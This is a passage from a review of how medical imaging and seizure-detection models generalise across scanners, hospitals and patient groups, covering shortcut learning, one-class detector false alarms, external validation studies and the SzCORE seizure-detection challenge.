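For microscope slides, *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new scanner model as a major change requiring full re-validation, but accepts a smaller check for an upgrade within the same model. It suggests running some slides through both the old and new systems and comparing the software's final results, which can reveal a shift in scores before the new scanner goes into routine use.

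## How changes of scanner, hospital and patient group affect detection in images

How a detector's scores and its ranking of patients change at a new hospital depends on what it learned in training. Resetting the threshold can't repair poor ranking, and it doesn't explain why the scores moved. A supervised detector learns whatever separated diseased from healthy scans in its training hospitals, including features unrelated to disease, and it may miss disease where those features are absent. A one-class detector learns what its healthy training scans looked like, so a new scanner or an ageing brain can give a healthy person a high anomaly score. Studies have found both failures, but also supervised detectors that raise more false alarms at a new hospital and one-class detectors that miss more disease there.

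### Cues that go with disease in one hospital

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes shortcut learning as the use of features that predict the label in the training data but have no causal link to it. The best-known medical example is a pneumonia detector that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, using X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking for pneumonia, gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network could easily do this, since a second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays.

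The odds of pneumonia were 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH, so a network that learned the training data perfectly would give a Mount Sinai X-ray 43 times the odds of an otherwise identical NIH one. At a third hospital whose X-rays resembled the NIH's, it would discount real signs of pneumonia just as heavily. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. When the team resampled the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well on Indiana's X-rays as on X-rays from the two training hospitals.

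A single label can also cover several kinds of patient. *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a detector for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The detector's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. Drains are easy to see on an X-ray and are used to treat collapsed lungs, so the detector worked best on patients whose doctors had already found the condition.

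Hidden subtypes can make sensitivity fall at a new hospital even if the scanner is the same. Suppose a detector finds 95% of cases of an obvious subtype and 50% of cases of a subtle one. Its sensitivity is 86% at a hospital where 80% of cases are obvious, but 59% at one where 80% are subtle. The team that built the detector would see only the 86% unless someone had labelled the subtypes.

### How much accuracy supervised detectors lose

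Recent external tests show smaller average losses than the pneumonia example. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for studies published since 2022 that tested a diagnostic model for CT or MRI both on its own hospital's patients and on patients from elsewhere. They screened 318 records, excluded 211 for having no external test, and kept six studies. The median fall in AUROC was about 0.03. In an earlier review they cite, 81% of 86 radiology algorithms did worse on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10.

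Four of the six studies reported sensitivity and specificity for both tests.

| Task | Sensitivity, own hospital | Sensitivity, elsewhere | Specificity, own hospital | Specificity, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 and influenza, chest CT | 87.9% | 83.4% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 96% | 95% | 68% | 67% |
| Nasopharynx, MRI | 79.5% | 74.3% | 91% | 92.8% |
| Neck fractures, CT | 85% | 86% | 94% | 70% |

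Suleman and colleagues conclude that specificity falls most, but only the neck-fracture study supports this. In two of the other three studies, specificity rose and sensitivity fell by about five percentage points. Lower scores at the new hospital with an unchanged threshold would produce this pattern. In the neck-fracture study, the new patients were older trauma patients, and age-related changes in the spine may look like fractures to the software. According to the review, that study compared 50 people with fractures and 50 without. If so, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

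The small average fall in AUROC also does not show whether thresholds transfer. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a case study of pneumonia detection in children, warns that a model's predicted probabilities can also become inaccurate.

Published results are probably also biased towards models that generalise well. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies included any external test, and none tested for noise or a change of scanner. The average Dice was slightly higher in studies with an external test (0.905) than in those without (0.887). The difference could be due to chance, but the reviewers suggest that teams with strong models may be more willing to test them on outside data.

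Some models keep their accuracy on new data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists one brain-imaging model whose accuracy was 96.4% on its original data and 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India. It also counts a second imaging model as having kept its performance, though the entry gives only external figures. Models that used voice recordings lost much more, in one case falling from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.78. Some image models also lost a lot. The glaucoma networks of Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed, which were trained on a single collection of photographs, lost 0.21 on average. A supervised detector is therefore likely to lose anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.2, and a hospital has to test the detector on its own patients to find out how much.

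### Healthy scans that look unfamiliar

One-class detectors have a more basic problem, because their score measures only unfamiliarity. In *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021) trained a variational autoencoder on T2 scans of 653 healthy people from one British collection. They scored each slice by its average reconstruction error and compared new healthy slices from the same collection with slices from a collection of tumour patients. Slices that showed a tumour scored higher than the healthy ones 92% of the time, and slices from the tumour patients that showed no tumour did so 84% of the time.

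If the scores in both collections follow bell curves of the same width, the second figure means the tumour-free slices score 1.4 standard deviations higher on average. A threshold that flags 5% of healthy slices from the training collection would then flag about 40% of the tumour-free slices from the other. Some of this may be real disease, since a tumour can swell or displace tissue in neighbouring slices, but the detector cannot distinguish this from other causes. Adjusting the brightness of all the scans to match one reference scan made almost no difference (85% instead of 84%).

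Heer and colleagues tried to distinguish lesions from scanner changes by how the reconstruction error spreads. A lesion should produce large errors in a small area, and a new scanner should produce small errors everywhere. A score based on this idea detected tumour slices with an AUROC of 0.65, worse than the 0.72 of the plain reconstruction error. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) applied a related idea to images of factory products, splitting each image's deviations into a pattern shared across the image and a few isolated ones. Real defects also contain shared patterns, so removing these can make detection worse. Diffuse disease would presumably cause the same problem in medical images.

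Bercea, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, measured the effect of each change separately. They trained a variational autoencoder on 434 scans of healthy white women, all from Siemens scanners, then tested how well it detected Alzheimer's disease in groups that differed from the training group in one respect. The table gives two AUROCs for each group. One compares the patients with healthy people from the same group. The other compares them with healthy women from the original group, as researchers often do when they have no healthy scans from the patients' hospital.

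| Test group | Healthy scans | Alzheimer's scans | AUROC against own group's healthy | AUROC against original healthy women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women, Siemens | 122 | 131 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| White women, Philips | 171 | 73 | 0.547 | 0.503 |
| White women, GE | 70 | 36 | 0.646 | 0.602 |
| White men, Siemens | 480 | 188 | 0.617 | 0.867 |
| Black women, Siemens | 103 | 16 | 0.564 | 0.555 |
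| Asian women, Siemens | 18 | 8 | 0.736 | 0.651 |

The detector ranked ill men above healthy men about as well as it ranked ill women above healthy women, but men's scores were higher overall, whether or not they were ill. Comparing ill men with healthy women therefore raises the AUROC to 0.867, but the increase has little to do with Alzheimer's disease. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a threshold that flags 5% of the healthy women would flag about 31% of the healthy men.

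A new scanner doesn't always raise scores. On Philips machines, patients with Alzheimer's disease scored no higher than healthy women on Siemens machines, so the detector would miss nearly all of them at that threshold. It was already a poor detector (AUROC 0.646), so its sensitivity may have been low even without the change of scanner.

The evidence on race is weaker than Bercea and colleagues suggest. They report a 330% fall in the area under the precision–recall curve for Black women, from 0.648 to 0.151, but they divided the fall by the lower figure. Divided by the higher one, it is 77%. Most of this fall occurs because the measure drops when a smaller share of the people tested are ill, and that share was 52% in the original group and 13% among the Black women. The AUROC doesn't depend on that share, and it fell by 0.08, about one standard error with only 16 patients. The study is too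 small to show whether the detector works worse for Black women, and the group of Asian women is smaller still.

### Eight one-class detectors on brain scans

The largest test of these effects is the benchmark that Frotscher and colleagues published in December 2025. They trained one-class detectors on 2,976 T1 scans and 2,972 T2 scans from six scanners, all of healthy people aged 6 to 89. They then tested the detectors on 332 people with brain tumours, 614 with strokes, 68 with multiple sclerosis (MS) and 54 with white-matter lesions (small patches of damage that become common with age), and on healthy people from other collections.

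Four of the eight detectors rebuild the scan. Disyre learns to undo artificial damage, ANDi is a diffusion model that uses noise at several scales, RIAD fills in hidden patches, and IterMask is an earlier version of Liang and colleagues' shrinking-mask software. The other four, the feature autoencoder, PatchCore, reverse distillation and UniAD, use features from networks trained on ordinary photographs. UniAD adds noise to these features and then rebuilds them.

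The earlier Dice range of 0.03 to 0.65 used the best possible threshold for each test set, while the table uses a threshold fixed beforehand. The results for strokes and white-matter lesions are from T1 scans.

| Detector | Tumours, T2 | Strokes, familiar scanners | Strokes, unfamiliar scanners | MS, T2 | White-matter lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | 0.645 | 0.432 | 0.384 | 0.172 | 0.109 |
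| ANDi | 0.425 | 0.281 | 0.209 | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| IterMask | 0.257 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| RIAD | 0.236 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| Feature autoencoder | 0.467 | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| UniAD | 0.381 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| PatchCore | 0.372 | 0.148 | 0.149 | 0.015 | 0.049 |
| Reverse distillation | 0.283 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.035 | 0.027 |

Lesion size and contrast affected detection more than anything else. Every detector did far worse on MS and white-matter lesions than on T2 tumours, which are large and bright. On T1 scans, where tumours stand out less, Disyre's Dice score fell to 0.264, from 0.645 on T2, and the feature autoencoder did best with 0.437.

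Frotscher and colleagues describe a trade-off between detectors that rebuild the scan, which marked lesions best but whose performance dropped more on unfamiliar scanners, and feature detectors, which were more stable but missed small lesions. To separate the effect of the scanner from that of lesion size, they sorted the stroke patients into four groups by total lesion volume. Within each group, they compared patients scanned on machines that had supplied training scans with patients scanned on other machines. For the largest strokes, Disyre, ANDi and IterMask all did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners. Among the feature detectors, only the feature autoencoder did significantly worse, and only in the two middle groups.

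The trade-off is uneven, because only two of the four detectors that rebuild the scan, Disyre and ANDi, mark lesions notably well, and the other two are among the weakest. Disyre also had a higher Dice score on strokes from unfamiliar scanners (0.384) than any feature detector had on strokes from familiar ones (0.183 at best), so a hospital that wanted strokes outlined would still choose it. The feature detectors were steadier partly because a Dice score as low as 0.15 has little room to fall.

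### False alarms in healthy brains

The detectors' robustness also looks different on healthy subjects. The next table gives the percentage of voxels that each detector wrongly marked as abnormal on T1 scans, at the same fixed thresholds. Frotscher and colleagues consider the familiar scans similar to the training data. Two other sets come from several hospitals, one scanned at 3 tesla and the other at 1.5. The last two columns cover 725 healthy people from an ageing study, split by sex.

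| Detector | Familiar scans | Other hospitals, 3 T | Other hospitals, 1.5 T | Ageing study, women | Ageing study, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| ANDi | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| IterMask | 1.7 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| RIAD | 8.3 | 10.6 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 14.1 |
| Feature autoencoder | 0.22 | 1.23 | 1.44 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| UniAD | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 3.16 | 4.95 |
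| PatchCore | 0.03 | 0.47 | 1.84 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Reverse distillation | 1.3 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

PatchCore's Dice on strokes was the same on familiar and unfamiliar scanners, but it wrongly marked more than 50 times as much healthy tissue on the 1.5-tesla scans as on the familiar ones. Measuring Dice on patients alone would not reveal this. The collections also differ in the people scanned and in image quality, so the magnet may not be the only cause. Disyre had the fewest false positives on both sets from other hospitals and the best Dice on most lesions, so higher accuracy does not always come with lower robustness.

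All eight detectors marked more healthy tissue as abnormal in men than in women, by 13% to 77% on T1 scans. Bercea and colleagues found a difference in the same direction after training only on women. The difference remained when Frotscher and colleagues trained on both sexes, so adding men to the training data may not remove it. Neither team found the cause. In the earlier study, errors were still higher in men when the researchers compared men and women of similar age and brain volume.

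False positives also rose with age for all eight detectors. The training scans covered a wide range of ages, but about 59% came from two collections of children, teenagers and young adults, so old brains, and the shrinkage that is normal at 75, were comparatively rare. Some of the false positives may also be real white-matter damage that nobody had outlined, because the researchers assumed the healthy volunteers had no lesions. Age had almost no effect on Dice scores in tumour patients.

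An obvious remedy is to compare each person with people of the same age and sex. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* describes this kind of approach, called normative modelling, as an alternative to assigning everyone to a disease category. Frotscher and colleagues suggest setting separate thresholds for different groups but did not test this. To limit false alarms to 1% with conformal calibration, separate thresholds for the two sexes would require only about 200 healthy scans in total, but also dividing by decade of age and make of scanner would soon require thousands.

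### Fixed thresholds and more healthy scans

Frotscher and colleagues set their fixed thresholds on 92 other scans covering all four kinds of lesion. For tumours, this lowered Dice by at most about 0.03 compared with the best threshold for the test patients. The proportional drop was much larger for small lesions. On T2 scans of MS, PatchCore's Dice fell from 0.058 to 0.015, and Disyre's from 0.205 to 0.172. The published counts imply that 37 of the validation patients had tumours and only eight had MS, so the threshold with the best average Dice was bound to suit tumours. A hospital that mixes diseases in its validation set will get a threshold that suits common diseases with large lesions.

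When the researchers trained on only 3% of the T1 data, or 92 scans, all but one of the seven detectors they retested had almost the same Dice on the validation scans as before. False positives on the healthy scans most like the training data also stayed about the same, except for UniAD and IterMask. One explanation is that a detector can't learn which deviations matter from healthy scans, however many it trains on. But the researchers set out to change only the number of scans, not their variety. They also measured false positives only on those familiar healthy scans, where having too few scanners or older people in the training data would show least. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from adding 1.5-tesla scans or more people over 70.

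### What reduces the loss

Training on scans from several hospitals is the best-supported remedy for supervised detectors. In Suleman and colleagues' review, the accuracy of one such detector, for cancer that had spread to the bones, fell only from 92.3% to 91.1% elsewhere. They also cite a study of 610,000 chest X-rays from five institutions, in which models trained jointly did better on outside data than models trained at one site. But the pneumonia study shows that when a hospital where disease is much more common is added, the network can improve its predictions by recognising the hospital, so developers should balance the share of diseased cases across sites.

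Augmentation, which means altering or inventing training images to add variety, can make up for a lack of hospitals in the training data. In one study in the review, adding artificial lesions from a generative network to the training data raised an MS lesion detector's external AUROC from 0.836 to 0.933, close to its 0.95 on the original hospital's patients. Augmentation probably helped Disyre too. Its performance on the validation scans dropped when Frotscher and colleagues removed its random warping, mirroring and brightness changes. They did not add the same changes to the other detectors, so some of Disyre's lead may come from augmentation rather than its design.

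*SCORPION* (2025) offers a stricter test, with microscope images of the same tissue from five scanners, so any difference in a model's output must come from the scanner. The study also varied the visual style of training images and penalised the model for giving different answers to two versions of the same image. This made its predictions more consistent across scanners without making them less accurate. Such a dataset is harder to build in radiology because patients seldom have the same MRI on five machines.

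Developers can also try to remove information about the scanner from the network. *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation* (2026) adds a classifier to nnU-Net that predicts where a scan came from, and trains the network to suppress the features the classifier uses. The new scanner's images need no labels. This method found more lesions than five other approaches and kept false detections down. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) presents a related method, which trains a network to imitate the intermediate layers of a specialist one. The researchers added artificial shortcuts to the training images, then tested the network on images where the same marks appeared equally often in ill and healthy people. It did at least as well there as a network trained on clean images.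 However, the artificial marks are simpler than real shortcuts, and developers can't run this check if they don't know what the shortcut is.

The evidence for broad pretraining is weaker. Suleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on several types of medical image raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by up to 8%. The four feature detectors in the brain benchmark all started from networks trained on millions of photographs, yet PatchCore and reverse distillation still marked far more healthy tissue as abnormal on 1.5-tesla scans. Networks trained on large medical collections may do better, but Frotscher and colleagues left them out because no recent one-class method had shown leading results with them.

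Adapting a one-class detector to a new scanner is harder than adapting a supervised one. A new hospital can easily supply unlabelled scans, but they come from both healthy and ill people. If the software makes all of them look like the healthy training data, it also makes disease look healthy. *When Unsupervised Domain Adaptation meets One-class Anomaly Detection* (2025) avoids this problem by assuming that anomalies are rare. That assumption would fail in a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, and the paper's experiments used standard datasets of everyday images.

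Using a few local scans known to be healthy avoids the problem. In *Renormaly* (2026), a study of industrial inspection, existing one-class detectors gained 12 to 18 percentage points of AUROC on one benchmark when given four normal images from the new setting. If the same held for brain scans, a hospital could recover much of the loss in an afternoon. But four scans would probably not be enough, because healthy people differ from one another much more than factory parts do.

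### Both kinds of detector under the same shift

Few researchers have tested supervised and one-class detectors on the same change of hospital. Lian and colleagues' eye benchmark comes closest, but its external sets differed from the training images in scanner, patients and diseases at once, so it is unclear which change made the specificity of DRA and PatchCore fall so much on one of those sets.

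*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* isolates the effect of the scanner better. The researchers had 50 breast cancer cases from each of three slide scanners. They trained the models and chose the threshold on two scanners, tested on the third, and repeated this until each scanner had been the unfamiliar one. All the models learned from labelled cells, so the test doesn't compare supervised and unsupervised detectors, but a brain or eye benchmark could use the same rotation.

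In the breast MRI study by Oviedo and colleagues, every detector learned from labelled cancers. Neither FCDD, which models normal breasts, nor the plain classifier performed much worse at other hospitals, where FCDD's AUROC was 0.07 higher than the classifier's. A third detector, which also models normal breasts but doesn't produce its own map of the abnormal area, had an AUROC only 0.02 higher than the classifier's, so most of FCDD's advantage may come from its particular design. When FCDD and the classifier were both set to find 97% of cancers on the external scans, FCDD cleared 26 of 221 cancer-free breasts and the classifier cleared 22.

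Differences in how brightly patients' healthy breast tissue appears on the scan harmed detection more than the change of hospital did. In some women, this tissue takes up a lot of the contrast dye, and the resulting brightness can hide a tumour or resemble one. All the detectors did worse as this background brightness increased. FCDD performed best at every level, but learning what normal breasts look like did not prevent this drop in performance.

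## Detecting seizures in brain and heart recordings

A seizure detector that runs all week can raise many false alarms even when its specificity is high, because it scores a new piece of signal every few seconds. If each piece is 10 seconds long, the detector scores 60,480 of them in a week, and a specificity of 99.9% per piece still produces about 60 false alarms. The same specificity would be excellent for a detector that reads one chest X-ray per patient, which can raise at most one false alarm for each.

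Seizures are also rare and short. SeizeIT2, a public collection of recordings from wearable sensors, contains 886 seizures in 11,640 hours from 125 people with epilepsy. *FedCareX*, a paper on predicting seizures, gives their average length as 58 seconds. At that length, they take up about 14 hours, or 0.12% of the recordings.

Reintjes, Hagenbeck and colleagues (2025), in *ECG-Based Detection of Epileptic Seizures in Real-World Wearable Settings*, cite a goal for wearable detectors of 90% sensitivity with two false alarms a week. Even if a device met this goal, most of its alarms would be false for a patient with few seizures. Someone who has 10 seizures a year would get nine correct alarms and 104 false ones, a precision of 8%. For someone who has a seizure every day, about three alarms in four would be correct. *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy* summarises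 surveys in which patients set a slightly less strict standard. They wanted more than 90% of seizures detected and less than one false alarm a day, and they thought a missed seizure did more harm than a false alarm.

Commercial devices come close to the sensitivity goal only for convulsive seizures, which shake the whole body. They detect 76% to 95% of these, according to *The research progress of wearable digital health technologies in epilepsy management*. False alarms remain a problem even for these seizures. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* reports that only about 15% of alerts from one wristband, the Embrace2, are real seizures, and that brushing teeth, cycling or preparing food can set off such devices. The false-alarm rate also depends on who wears the device and when. In *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System*, the rate was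 0.83, compared with 0.2 in an earlier study with the same sensors, and the researchers suggest that longer waking time and more children explain the rise. *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* examined 2,876 alarms from a night-time device in 65 children. The hours from 6 to 9 a.m. made up 21% of the monitored period but produced 30% of the false alarms, so a stricter threshold around waking might help.

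A detector that only counts seizures for a doctor to review can be useful without meeting the goal, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, whereas a live alarm can wake a parent at night. Doctors usually rely on the patient's diary for this count, but patients left 44% to 56% of their seizures unreported in hospital studies cited in *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)* (McWilliam, Viana and colleagues, 2025).

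### The SzCORE challenge

Published detectors for hospital EEG appear to perform fairly well, with a median sensitivity of 81.4% and a median of 0.3 false alarms an hour (about 50 a week) in the review that McWilliam and colleagues cite. Most such figures come from the detectors' own developers. In *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors independently, using the SzCORE scoring rules described earlier.

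The organisers invited teams to submit finished detectors and ran 28 of them on recordings that no team had seen. The recordings came from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy hospital and totalled 4,360 hours. Three specialists had marked 398 seizures in them, about one every 11 hours. Teams could train on any data, and 15 of the 20 distinct designs used a large collection of labelled seizures from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia.

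The table shows some of the results, averaged over patients. The last column gives the F1 score the developers had reported on test data they chose themselves.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Precision | False alarms per day | F1 | Developers' own F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer (winner) | 37% | 29% | 1 | 32% | – |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 58% | 21% | 14 | 30% | 68% |
| S4Seizure, strict threshold | 30% | 25% | 2 | 27% | 62–70% |
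| S4Seizure, middle threshold | 49% | 19% | 7 | 27% | 62–70% |
| S4Seizure, lax threshold | 56% | 14% | 13 | 22% | 62–70% |
| EventNet | 60% | 8% | 20 | 14% | 22–52% |
| Random Forest | 5% | 4% | 1 | 5% | 80% |
| ConvNet | 75% | 1% | 163 | 3% | 80–90% |
| STORM | 99% | 1% | 290 | 2% | 76% |

The winner raised 1.34 false alarms a day and missed nearly two thirds of the seizures. Nearly all the other detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, but there is no developer-reported figure for the winner.

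The winner's average rates imply roughly 150 detected seizures and 240 false alarms over the 182 days of recording, a precision near 38%. The published figure of 29% is lower mainly because the scoring counts precision as zero for any patient in whom the detector never raised an alarm.

The three S4Seizure entries differ only in their threshold. Changing it to allow seven false alarms a day instead of about two raised sensitivity by 19 percentage points, but another six a day added only seven more. The F1 ranking does not show this trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms. A hospital with technicians to check every alarm might prefer DeepSOZ-HEM to the winner, because DeepSOZ-HEM finds 58% of seizures and has nearly the same F1.

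Commercial software seems to be ahead of the challenge entries. Dan and colleagues call their best detectors competitive, but they quote an F1 score of 44.1% for the commercial product Encevis, well above 32%. That score comes from a similar but separate set of recordings with slightly more lenient scoring, so the true gap could be smaller.

In 15 of the 65 patients, all five leading detectors had an F1 of zero, so average sensitivity is a poor guide to how well a detector will work for a particular patient. Short seizures were harder to detect. The seizures found by fewer than a quarter of the detectors lasted a median of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those found by more than three quarters. The detectors usually raised different false alarms, and for 91% of false alarms, fewer than a quarter of the detectors agreed. A hospital could probably remove many false alarms by requiring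 several detectors to agree, but it would also miss the seizures that only one or two detectors find.

### Why the same detector scores 0.71 and 0.14

EventNet's results show how much of the gap comes from the recordings. *RobustSeiz* (September 2026) reports a test of EventNet on part of the Temple University data that was not used to train it. EventNet found nearly the same share of seizures there (64%) as in Denmark (60%), but its false alarms rose from 11 a day on the Temple data to 20 in Denmark, and its F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.14.

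The drop follows mostly from how often seizures occur. Let S be the sensitivity, n the number of seizures per day of recording and f the number of false alarms per day. Then

precision = S × n / (S × n + f)

The Temple University test recordings are short excerpts around events, with about 64 seizures per day of recording after merging close ones. At that rate, a detector with 64% sensitivity and 11.3 false alarms per day has a precision of 78%. The Danish patients had about 2.2 seizures a day, which would lower precision to 11% even if sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stayed the same. EventNet's actual precision in Denmark was 8%, close to what the lower seizure rate alone would produce.

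F1 scores from curated collections are a poor guide to hospital use. Dan and colleagues found that detectors ranked in a similar order on the Danish recordings and on another set of continuous hospital recordings (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation between the Danish ranking and the ranking on the Temple University excerpts was 0.54. *DANCE* (2026) describes a newer detector with the best result so far on the Temple University data, but that result may not carry over to recordings that last for days.

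Other favourable results come from detectors trained and tested on the same patient. Ingolfsson, Cossettini and colleagues reported 100% sensitivity and no false alarms on CHB-MIT, a widely used collection of children's EEG, in *Towards Long-term Non-invasive Monitoring for Epilepsy via Wearable EEG Devices* (2021). Their detector had learned from other recordings of each child it was tested on. This is realistic for someone who has spent a week in hospital, but not for a new patient.

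General-purpose AI models can now do some of this work without training on labelled seizures for the task. In *EEGAgentBench*, the models choose among ten signal-processing tools and list the times of seizures in recordings of up to four hours. GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 0.530 on CHB-MIT recordings, compared with 0.069 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6-sol did better still. These scores are not comparable with the winner's 0.32 in Denmark, because the benchmark uses shorter recordings and balances the numbers with and without seizures.

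### Poor contacts, filters and noise

Many things change at once when a detector moves to a new hospital, but *RobustSeiz* tested one change at a time. It ran four detectors, including the challenge winner and EventNet, on public recordings that were not used to train them, then altered the same recordings in 36 ways and measured the effect of each. Seventeen alterations imitate recording conditions, such as a detached electrode or a different filter, and 13 imitate noise, such as mains interference. The other six are worst-case disturbances.

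Eight combinations of the four detectors and three collections were valid, which gave 240 tests with realistic disturbances. In 57 of them, F1 fell by at least 0.02 and by more than chance variation between patients would explain. Filtering out mains interference did almost no harm. Poor electrode contact, which adds slow drifts to the signal, did the most harm. The table shows its effect on the Temple University recordings at 200 microvolts, the highest level tested.

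| Detector | Sensitivity, clean | Sensitivity, poor contact | F1, clean | F1, poor contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| EEGNet | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| EventNet | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| EEGWaveNet | 0.47 | about the same | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The first two detectors raised only 4% as many false alarms as before, so the ward would have seemed calmer and nothing would have alerted the staff that the software was missing nearly every seizure.

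The cause is a routine step in the software. Both detectors divide each channel by its standard deviation over the whole recording, so that patients with strong and weak signals look alike to the network. If slow noise with standard deviation σₙ is added to an EEG with standard deviation σₛ, the EEG reaches the network multiplied by

g = 1 / √(1 + σₙ² / σₛ²)

When the noise is three times as large as the EEG, g is 0.32, and a seizure appears at about a third of its real size. A later filter removes the slow noise but doesn't restore the scale. In 12 recordings, the researchers measured a median g of 0.27 for SeizureTransformer and 0.15 for EEGNet at 200 microvolts. Filtering before dividing should prevent most of this shrinkage. The shrinkage wouldn't explain all of the lost sensitivity, because EventNet does no such scaling and also lost more than half its sensitivity.

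EventNet takes the raw signal as input. When the researchers added a standard filter to one collection of Italian recordings, its F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.61 and its false alarms fell by 41%. Some of the apparent failure to generalise may therefore be fixable without retraining. But the same filter lowered F1 by up to 0.08 in detectors that already had one, and a narrower version lowered it by up to 0.26, so no single setting suits every detector.

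Disturbances could also delay the detection of seizures that were still caught. Poor electrode contact lengthened EEGNet's median delay by 24 seconds, though it then detected only 10 seizures instead of 196. The longest added delay, 62 seconds, came from worst-case disturbances, tiny changes calculated to mislead one particular detector, which could eliminate nearly all its detections. Doctors treat a convulsive seizure as an emergency after five minutes, so a one-minute delay takes up a fifth of that time.

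A detector with a reliable measure of its own uncertainty could at least warn users when it was performing poorly. To look for such a measure, the researchers ran two of the networks five times on each recording, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and measured how often the runs agreed. Under noise and poor contact, agreement rose as detection collapsed, because all the runs reported no seizure. Agreement dropped in only 13 of the 53 cases in which F1 fell materially. This check used ten patients from each collection, but the rise in agreement makes sense because a weak signal looks like ordinary background.

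The researchers conclude that robustness is independent of accuracy on clean recordings, based on a rank correlation of 0.50 between clean F1 and the worst F1 under realistic disturbance. The correlation covers only eight combinations, so it is compatible with no relationship or with a strong one. A detector with a low clean F1 also cannot lose much. A high clean F1 does not guarantee robustness, since EventNet had the highest and still lost 0.33. The disturbances were simulated, with sizes chosen from general knowledge of EEG equipment, so nobody yet knows how often the worst of them occur on real wards.

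### Finding seizures in the heartbeat without learning from seizures

Detectors that learn only from seizure-free signals would spare hospitals the work of collecting labelled seizures, and some EEG comparisons have found them better than supervised ones. *Unsupervised Multivariate Time-Series Transformers for Seizure Identification on EEG* (2023) describes an autoencoder with up to 16% higher sensitivity than supervised networks. Its developers attribute this to the shortage of seizures to train the supervised networks on. *Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Learning Approaches for EEG Seizure Prediction* (2023) reports that neither kind was consistently better on two large datasets and that a threshold is hard to set without labelled validation data. Both papers report developers' own results, and such results fell sharply in the SzCORE challenge.

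Reintjes and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale with the ECG recordings in SeizeIT2. Many seizures disturb the nerves that regulate the heart, and a chest sensor is easier to live with than electrodes on the scalp. They tuned three methods on 96 patients and tested them on 29 others, who had 163 usable seizures.

Two of the methods, Matrix Profile and MADRID, need no training. Matrix Profile cuts the recording into short pieces and scores each one by its distance from the most similar other piece, so a stretch of heartbeat unlike any other scores high. MADRID does the same for many piece lengths. The third method, TimeVQVAE-AD, is a one-class detector. It turns the signal into a sequence of symbols and trains a network on seizure-free stretches to fill in hidden symbols. The score for a stretch is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual symbols.

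TimeVQVAE-AD did best when an alarm had to fall within the seizure itself. It found 82.8% of seizures and raised 26.1 false alarms an hour, or more than 600 a day. Reintjes and colleagues compare this with ChronoNet, a supervised network that another team ran on the EEG in SeizeIT2. ChronoNet found 84.2% of seizures but raised 100.5 false alarms an hour, nearly four times as many.

This is weak evidence for one-class detection. The two detectors used different signals, so the result could reflect the difference between heart and scalp recordings as much as the difference in training. Nobody ran a supervised detector on the same heart signal under the same rules. TimeVQVAE-AD also depended on labels, because the researchers used them to remove seizures from its training data and to choose its threshold on the 96 tuning patients.

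The comparison also depends on the choice of ChronoNet. The same team's other supervised detector, a simpler classifier called a support vector machine, found 71.1% of seizures at 11.0 false alarms an hour. TimeVQVAE-AD found 36.9% when Reintjes and colleagues tightened its threshold to reduce false alarms to 8.6 an hour. At these lower false-alarm rates, which are closer to being practical for patients, supervised detection on EEG is well ahead.

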